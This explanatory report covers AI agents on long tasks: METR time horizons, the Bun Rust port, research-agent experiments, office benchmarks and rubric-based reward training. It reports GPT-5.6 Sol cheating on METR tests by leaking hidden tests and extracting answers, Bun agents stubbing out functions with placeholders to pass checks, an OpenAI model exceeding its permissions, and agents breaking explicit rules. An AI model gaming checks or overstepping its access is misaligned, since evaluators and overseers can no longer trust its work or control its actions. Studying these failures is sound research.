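| A model's own errors lead to more errors unless it reasons first | Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | No repetition found |
| Chains of problems go worse than multiplication predicts | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, o4-mini | No repetition found |
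| Exact tracking fails after 19 to 31 changes | Claude 4.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | No repetition found |
| Models struggle to combine common sense with arithmetic | Open models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 | No repetition found |

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, though three of the models, including Kimi K2.5, still completed at least 79.8% of the very long tasks. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. A performance score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software engineering, but by only 0.03 on extracting structured information from documents.

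*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes that unfold in several stages. In one part of the test, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored only about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short tasks. Astra's score fell much less when it worked in OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can greatly affect how long it stays reliable.

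Self-conditioning is harder to assess. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but the later steps may simply have been harder. A proper test would involve rewriting the histories given to current reasoning models, as Sinha and colleagues did with older models.

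The way researchers count steps is also a problem. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's **work**, the number of operations it needs, from its **depth**, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing its next commands. Renaming 1,000 files is a lot of work, but a short script can do it in one turn. The team told agents how many turns they had and looked for the smallest limit at which the agents still succeeded. Among the automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns.

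Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks. Each has several segments that build on one another, and every segment contains a problem that an agent can discover only by running commands. None of the six current models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed half of these tasks. Depth predicted difficulty even after the team controlled for the amount of work. OpenAI's olympiad model reasoned for hours without tools or internet access, so by this measure each of its proofs had a depth of one.

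## Long tasks that a program can check

Current models struggled with Huang and colleagues' deep tasks, but agents have done far larger software projects when a program could show them at every stage what was still wrong. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the models publicly available on 1 March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on one class of software engineering (SWE) task. METR's figure for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours.

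### Working against a test suite

Greenblatt's estimate covers software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check and which need only ideas already on the internet. Models do especially well at replacing an existing program with one that is, for example, faster or more secure. The agent writes a large set of tests, then repeatedly changes the program and reruns the tests. Suppose the replacement fails 400 of 5,000 tests. The agent changes the code to fix one failure and reruns all the tests. If 399 tests now fail, it keeps the change, and if 450 fail, the change did harm. A bad decision wastes some computing time but rarely ruins the project, for the same reason that checking every step lets a model complete longer chains of steps.

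The method needs a program that an agent can improve bit by bit, and good tests that are fairly easy to write and take little time or compute to run. Greenblatt thinks it works less well for software that depends on clever algorithms or runs many processes at once. The agent's tests may also be wrong, so he suggests having several AIs write separate sets.

Greenblatt tried the method on two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to beating a commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and push them to continue, because they tended to stop before attempting any serious improvement.

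On a third project the agents got much less done, although the results were just as easy to check. The task was to improve AI research that people had already optimised heavily, and the agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. Tests can quickly rule out bad ideas, but the agents still had to come up with promising ones, and they were poor at this. They spent most of their time on small adjustments.

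Greenblatt estimated all these human times himself. He doesn't name the projects, and nobody timed people doing them. The agents also left much of the two large projects undone, but a time horizon counts only completed tasks. Greenblatt thinks the horizon at 90% success is much shorter.

Greenblatt had expected horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as METR's. He now puts the ratio at around 20 and thinks well over 100 is plausible. He attributes most of the gap to the kind of task and some of it to METR's simpler scaffolds. An agent can check its own work as it goes on some tasks, while on others a developer can score the result but the agent can't easily do so while it works. Greenblatt thinks performance drops more between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. METR's suite includes tasks with hidden tests, where the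 agent can't easily see what it still has to fix.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing other software. In May 2026, its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on 535,496 lines of Zig (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

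Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so this isn't an independent test. Willison did confirm one of Sumner's claims, that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already ran on the new version. He found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was not yet among the public releases.

#### What the checks covered

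In Zig, programmers must release memory that a program no longer needs. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, the program may crash. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. The agents therefore had two automatic checks, the compiler and Bun's existing tests.

The tests suited the port unusually well because they were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.39 million comparisons between expected and actual results. Some checked for memory leaks. One changed a web project 100 times and checked that the development server detected each change, and another gave Bun a file with 25,000 nested levels to see whether it reported an error.

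#### What Sumner did

Sumner made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the old code, partly because he had done a similar translation by hand when he started Bun. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude saved this as a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

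The new code didn't compile at first, so the agents worked through the compiler's list of about 16,000 errors. Once the program ran, they worked on the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, several agents working in the same folder undid each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The compiler accepts placeholders, so it would not have caught this. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he made sure the tests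 were running and none had been skipped.

#### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside a line that checks a result runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users get. One such line added a file to a list and checked the outcome, so the port added the file in the developers' version but not in the users' version.

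Another fault arose because an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, though evidently no test did. The tests also couldn't show whether people would find the new code easy to maintain. Sumner judged that by reading the new code beside the old, which was possible because the translation was literal.

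#### How long the task really was

Three engineer-years is probably too high an estimate of how long any agent had to keep connected work on course. METR doesn't count work as long if many people could easily split it up, and much of the port consisted of separate files. Some problems involved the whole program, such as components that depended on each other, but much of the coordination came from Sumner's guide and workflows.

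The old program also already defined what the new one should do. People had been developing Bun since 2021, whereas a company that wants a new kind of product has no finished version to compare it with. The port is good evidence that agents can carry out a very large, well-specified project under supervision, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could have designed Bun.

### How METR arrives at its numbers

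METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times specialists need to complete it. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The specialists have about five years' experience on average. METR runs each model six times on every task, then fits a success curve for that model. The curve's shape depends only on the horizon and the slope.

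The curve is so simple that its slope and the 50% horizon determine the horizon at 80% success. At METR's average slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If a model solves more of the very long tasks and does no worse on the short ones, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. METR acknowledges this and suggests a more flexible curve.

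In its first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) changed the task suite in January and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, although most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. Lowering the horizons of old models and raising those of new ones makes growth look faster, so part of the difference between the two doubling times may come from the choice of tasks.

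The highest value on METR's tracker in the summer of 2026 was 16 hours or more, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added this result on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. Some of these take people far longer than the old ones and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The press figure of about one working week for the newest models comes from the November update.

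#### Few long tasks

The old suite had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the relevant range and argues that one or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's formula shows by how much. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of tasks of length *t*, its horizon is

$$h = t \times 2^{\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

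Suppose all 14 tasks take eight hours and the slope β is 0.6. A model that solves 6 of them would have a horizon of about 5.7 hours, and one that solves 8 would have a horizon nearly twice as long, at 11.2 hours. METR's actual estimates are steadier because they also use the shorter tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* also notes that most of these tasks were security challenges and machine-learning work, which OpenAI has said it trains its Codex models to do. A developer could therefore lengthen its models' horizons by training on similar tasks, without making them better at other long work. The article doesn't claim that any developer has done this to raise its score.

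Another problem is that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Equal steps on METR's chart may therefore represent unequal gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

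#### One model with three horizons

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

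| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If the model also cheats mainly when a task is hard for it, the remaining runs would overstate its ability. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

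METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The agents that left empty placeholders in Bun also passed a check without doing the work, but Sumner was reading their output and could change their instructions. In METR's test, reviewers could only decide afterwards how to count the run.

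### Two explanations for the same success

OpenAI's researchers could reasonably cite the Bun port, because the agents divided a large task into parts, found mistakes and kept working until the whole program worked, as a hard proof requires. Karpathy could cite it too, because developers train models heavily on software, and an agent that fixes code until the tests pass is doing what it was trained to do.

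Greenblatt's account makes it even harder to credit mathematics for long successful runs in software. When work is easy to check, developers can more easily train a model to do it, and the agent can keep correcting its mistakes as it works. Either effect could produce such runs even if practice on proofs had added nothing.

METR's July 2025 comparison of fields gives some evidence about which explanation matters more. Horizons were much shorter on tasks that required using a computer through its visual interface, even though a program can often check those tasks too, by looking at whether the right file or setting has changed. A checkable result was therefore not enough by itself to produce long horizons, and models' practice or their ability to read a screen must also have mattered. METR warned that its data for many of these other fields were weaker than for its own tasks.

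Models such as Astra have since become much better at using computers, but OpenAI had built Astra for such work. That fits Karpathy's view, though mathematics may also have helped. METR's tracker still describes horizons in other fields as growing exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within OpenAI, the company's agents had a success rate of only 46% on research tasks of two to four hours in October, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

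A better test would use a long task that a program can easily check but that no developer has trained models to do. For example, an agent could redesign a city's bus timetable, using a simulator that counts missed connections. If models trained on mathematics and software could improve the timetable through thousands of rounds, and models trained only on software could not, that would be evidence that mathematical practice carries over. If both did badly until they had practised on timetables, the result would support Karpathy's view.

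Another experiment would repeat the Bun port with the tests hidden until the end. The agents would have the same guide, budget and old code, but they would have to decide what to test and when the work was finished. Comparing the two ports would show how much the first one's success depended on tests that people had already written.

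## Long tasks without a reliable check

The internal OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture also did other long work at the company, which gives a rare look at how one model handled both a hard proof and ordinary research. One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found PowerCool, a new way to lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which OpenAI reports brought a significant improvement. Other contestants adopted it, and six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the model's work.

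PowerCool is a real contribution to AI research, but a program can score it by running the training and counting the steps. The problems OpenAI described were in parts of the work that no score covered. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions, so OpenAI paused access to it and added safeguards before restoring limited use. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. After OpenAI trained the model specifically for this skill, it kept to what users wanted for longer.

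The model's need for that extra training suggests that writing long proofs hadn't taught it to remember every kind of goal. A mathematician's goal is hard to forget because every step refers back to it, but an instruction about which folder to leave alone may matter only once, ten hours after the user gave it. The training seems to have reduced the forgetting, but OpenAI published no figures on the problem or the improvement, so we can't tell how serious it was.

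### Two research papers and their graders

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the people who graded their work had already spent months on the same questions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what came before.

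Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in an open-source scaffold. Each had a computer with full web access, GPUs for experiments and a $3,000 budget for model use. The agents were given five days, which the team later extended to six.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

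The papers were poor. The original authors gave the persona paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found its experiments "bizarre". The agent seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand, gave little reason for its choice of training data and used a possibly circular measure. The detector paper reported that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which Viet Nguyen called "proof by example". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

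The agents started well, with ideas similar to those of the human researchers, but they gave up on these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

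This happened even though each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, including the hand-picked traits and the general claim based on six failed signals. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A critical review is harder to act on than a failing software test, as in the Bun port, which shows an agent what to fix. The review lists fatal flaws beside minor ones, and the author has to work out which of them require a new experiment or a fresh start.

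The agents also managed their time and money badly. Both had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they finished, although they could check their budgets at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

The agents also broke explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread, and only one agent used the paid review the team had provided.

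To test whether the scaffold had caused the problems, the team repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But it used its whole budget in just over two days, again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion, and made no new contribution. Sol is apparently also the model that reportedly proved that non-sofic groups exist, once people knew to ask. If so, mathematical skill of that kind was not enough to produce an acceptable paper about AI.

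Two cases can't establish a success rate. Before the runs, the median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Both papers would fail 49% of the time at that rate, but only 4% of the time if the true rate were 80%. The result therefore counts against reliable success but not against occasional success.

The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results when their ideas failed. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from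 the borderline, and the AI reviewer found many of the same faults.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI sees much more research work by agents than any outside team can test. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the same post, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months.

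That figure covers only successes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes, so the data exclude the work that is hardest to judge. Researchers had also chosen which tasks to hand over.

Success rates have since risen. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in the autumn, though OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments to train and test models and 25% when writing code to run models for users. A lack of checks can't fully explain these differences, because code that runs models is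 presumably easier to test than many answers to technical questions.

OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ones.

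### Freelance projects and office work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from experienced freelancers, who took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours to complete them. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. An agent gets credit only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good, so a nearly finished project counts as a failure.

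When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, based on only the 218 projects that people had scored by then. Some of the rise may come from better scaffolds. In the newer tests, a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it, with up to 24 hours per project.

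One project required a redesigned engagement ring, as a 3D model with realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required pictures of a renovated bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which a judge would notice only by opening the file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human judgments of earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

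Results are more favourable on **GDPval**, an OpenAI benchmark. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues based its tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations (*GDPval*). Experts compare the model's whole deliverable with a person's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's as better, as good or worse. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching people in nearly all sectors.

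The GDPval result came within weeks of the 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index. People judged both, so human judging can't explain the difference. GDPval supplied the necessary context in the prompt and asked mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require professional design software. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on both wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out projects that involve direct contact with the client.

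#### Partial credit

Office work often has to satisfy many requirements at once, so a model can score far higher on partial completion than on complete success. BankerToolBench contains 100 tasks for junior investment bankers that take a person five hours on average. An AI grader scores each task against about 150 criteria. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, met slightly more than half of the criteria but met all the critically important ones on only 2% of tasks. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that bankers who reviewed the models' work would not have sent any of it to a client unchanged. If its errors were independent, a model that met each of 150 criteria 99% of the time would meet them all on only 22% of tasks.

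AA-Briefcase is closer to a long project, because its tasks come from work lasting several weeks. The model must find what it needs in thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 satisfied every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

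IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. That score includes partial credit, so the lead doesn't measure how many more of the completed assignments a client could use without changes. OpenAI also reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its internal follow-up with longer assignments.

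#### Computer use and starting a business

Import AI (2026) describes OSWorld 2.0 as a test of multi-hour computer use. A program can often check such work, so OSWorld 2.0 probably belongs with the checkable tasks, but it helps to separate trouble using a computer's interface from trouble with judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 72.9% for Fable 5.1. These percentages don't show whether a partly finished task earns credit.

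A business takes much longer to judge than a task on a screen. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. The plan is impressive, but it may take a year to learn whether anyone will pay for the service.

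| Test | Who or what judges | Length of the work | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People, against a professional's work | Median 11.5 hours for a person | Complete projects only |
| GDPval | Experts who don't know which work is AI-made | Single, well-defined assignments | Whole deliverables that match or beat a person's |
| BankerToolBench | Bankers, and an AI grader with a list of criteria | 5 hours on average for a person | Both partial and complete success |
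| AA-Briefcase | A list of criteria | Projects of several weeks | Both partial and complete success |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Presumably a program | Multi-hour computer use | Unclear from the headline figure |

### Why the agents fail

On the Remote Labor Index, the best evidence on freelance work, models' success doesn't fall as human completion time rises, and if anything it rises slightly. This doesn't support compounding error, in which small mistakes add up over many steps, as an explanation for poor results on long tasks, although it is a natural one. The models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that takes a person hours.

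OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. If errors came at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would then fall to 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but the reported rate is 35%. However, people may have corrected errors on the longer tasks or handed over only the long tasks that looked suitable.

Missing context explains more of the failures in office work. Models did well on GDPval, where the prompt supplied the background, and badly on AA-Briefcase, where they had to assemble it from scattered files. But it doesn't explain the failures in the research papers, because the agents had the question, the literature, their own results and reviews that named the main faults.

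Forgotten constraints played a part in that experiment. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration at first but later ignored them. The scaffold repeatedly condensed earlier text to make room for more, which can remove an instruction the agent still needs. OpenAI's experience suggests that training can reduce this problem. But neither paper would have succeeded even if the agents had kept it to nine pages.

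Poor judgement is the explanation that best fits the research failures. The agents didn't know how much evidence a claim needed, which criticism mattered most or when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about what to call this. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. OpenAI's researchers report the same weakness when they say they are better than the models at choosing directions. Practice in mathematics may not correct it, because a prover learns for certain when an attempt has succeeded, whereas a researcher has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

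Difficulty with tools and vision accounts for some of the low scores, particularly on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that designs a ring has to operate modelling software and notice when the prongs look wrong. Epoch AI considers models' visual and spatial reasoning weaker than their reasoning about text, though it is improving quickly. When its staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best models got about 40% right. Poor vision can't explain the problems with the research papers, though, and probably explains little of the trouble with scattered messages and transcripts.

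Newer models have narrowed several of these gaps. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen, the best result on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in under a year, and OpenAI's success rate on its longer research tasks nearly tripled in about seven months. Mathematical ability rose over the same period, but developers were also training models directly for computer use and office work. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

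In most of these benchmarks each task starts afresh, so they also measure little of the ability to learn on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel thought was missing. An Epoch AI experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite tested this ability on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons for later games, but their play didn't improve.

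## Whether checks can be built for other work

If Karpathy is right that ability grows where developers can check results, a good check for research papers or business reports should make models much better at writing them. Developers are building such checks with grading models, written rubrics and simulated workplaces. Training on these checks has improved models on short documents and on computer tasks of a few dozen steps. Projects that last for months are much harder, because models learn to exploit imperfect graders and long projects give them few attempts to learn from.

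### Comparing an answer with a reference

Outside mathematics, a program that matches text would reject many correct answers. Suppose the question is why a company's sales fell in March, and the reference answer is "the warehouse was shut for two weeks". A matching program would mark "a fortnight's closure of the depot" as wrong. A **grading model** is a language model that can recognise when two answers mean the same thing. It receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and returns a score that the training algorithm uses as the reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses this method in many subjects, with reference answers written by experts, taken from existing texts or generated by other models.

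In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much reference answers help. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The copy whose grader had reference answers scored 31.7%, compared with 23.9% for the copy whose grader had none.

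A reference is less useful when good answers can differ widely. Two good business reports may use different evidence and reach different conclusions. For GDPval, human experts needed more than an hour on average to compare finished pieces of work, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But even experts' judgments of such work are much noisier than a check of a numerical answer.

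### Scoring against a rubric

A **rubric** divides the judgement into separate criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to guide it. The model in training then writes 16 answers, and a grading model decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

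$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A criterion for avoiding a common mistake has a weight of 0.9.

The best variant, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, scored 35.9% on HealthBench. When the rubrics were written without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, about the same as grading against a reference directly. No people judged the trained models' answers. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards during training and also scored the main tests, so some of the gain could come from the models learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, whether or not they are better.

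A rubric can go wrong. Suppose a retailer asks for a short report on whether to renew the lease on its shop in Leeds, and the rubric for the report has six criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives revenue and costs for three years | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares renewal with two alternatives | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
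| Names at least five risks | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Lists next steps with dates | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **0.78** |

The bad report accurately shows three years of losses, then recommends renewing the lease for ten years because a new railway station will double the number of customers, although nobody plans to build one. It also lists fire, inflation and three other risks that apply to any shop. The good report recommends leaving because the new rent would exceed the shop's gross profit, and it discusses only the two risks that could change that conclusion.

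The bad report scores higher than the good one even though the grader notices the false claim. If the grader believes the station exists, the bad report gets a perfect 1.0. Raising the weight on false claims to 2.0 would put the good report ahead, 0.82 to 0.65, but only if the grader checks whether the station exists.

### Building a workplace that a program can inspect

A simulated workplace lets a program check what an agent did instead of what it wrote. The developer fills a closed computer environment with files, messages and working software, then starts several identical copies. An agent works on the same task in each copy. When it finishes, a program scores each attempt by inspecting the files and records, and the training algorithm compares the scores.

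In one task from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments, the agent updates a library catalogue. It has to read reports on deliveries, damage, donations and discarded books, compare them with the catalogue, and save a sorted list of additions and deletions. Before reinforcement learning, the model collected the right evidence but never saved the list; afterwards, it completed the task and checked the file.

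A program can also check for damage while an agent works. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains agents that help people study, and runs eight attempts from identical copies of a workspace. It records the workspace after every action, so it can detect a harmful change even if the agent later overwrites it.

Surge AI's tasks typically take 25 to 40 or more turns, and a simple pass or fail gave its model little to learn from. With four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks produced any reward. Giving credit for each criterion met raised that share to 82.7%, but it also means an agent can earn most of the reward for work that a client couldn't use. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of long professional tasks, avoids this by counting only work that meets its whole rubric.

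After supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, Surge AI's model gained 9.6 percentage points on Toolathlon, a public test of long computer tasks, and 5.3 on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service. Surge AI named its training collection after Toolathlon, so the gain on τ²-Bench is probably better evidence that the skills carry over.

Some simulated workplaces still depend on a grading model. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), also from Surge AI, describes a fictional seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. The researchers trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A grading model compared the agent's final response with a rubric written by experts. After training, the agent met every criterion on 36.8% of new tasks, up from 25.4%. Its score on Toolathlon also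 rose, from 18.8% to 25.6%.

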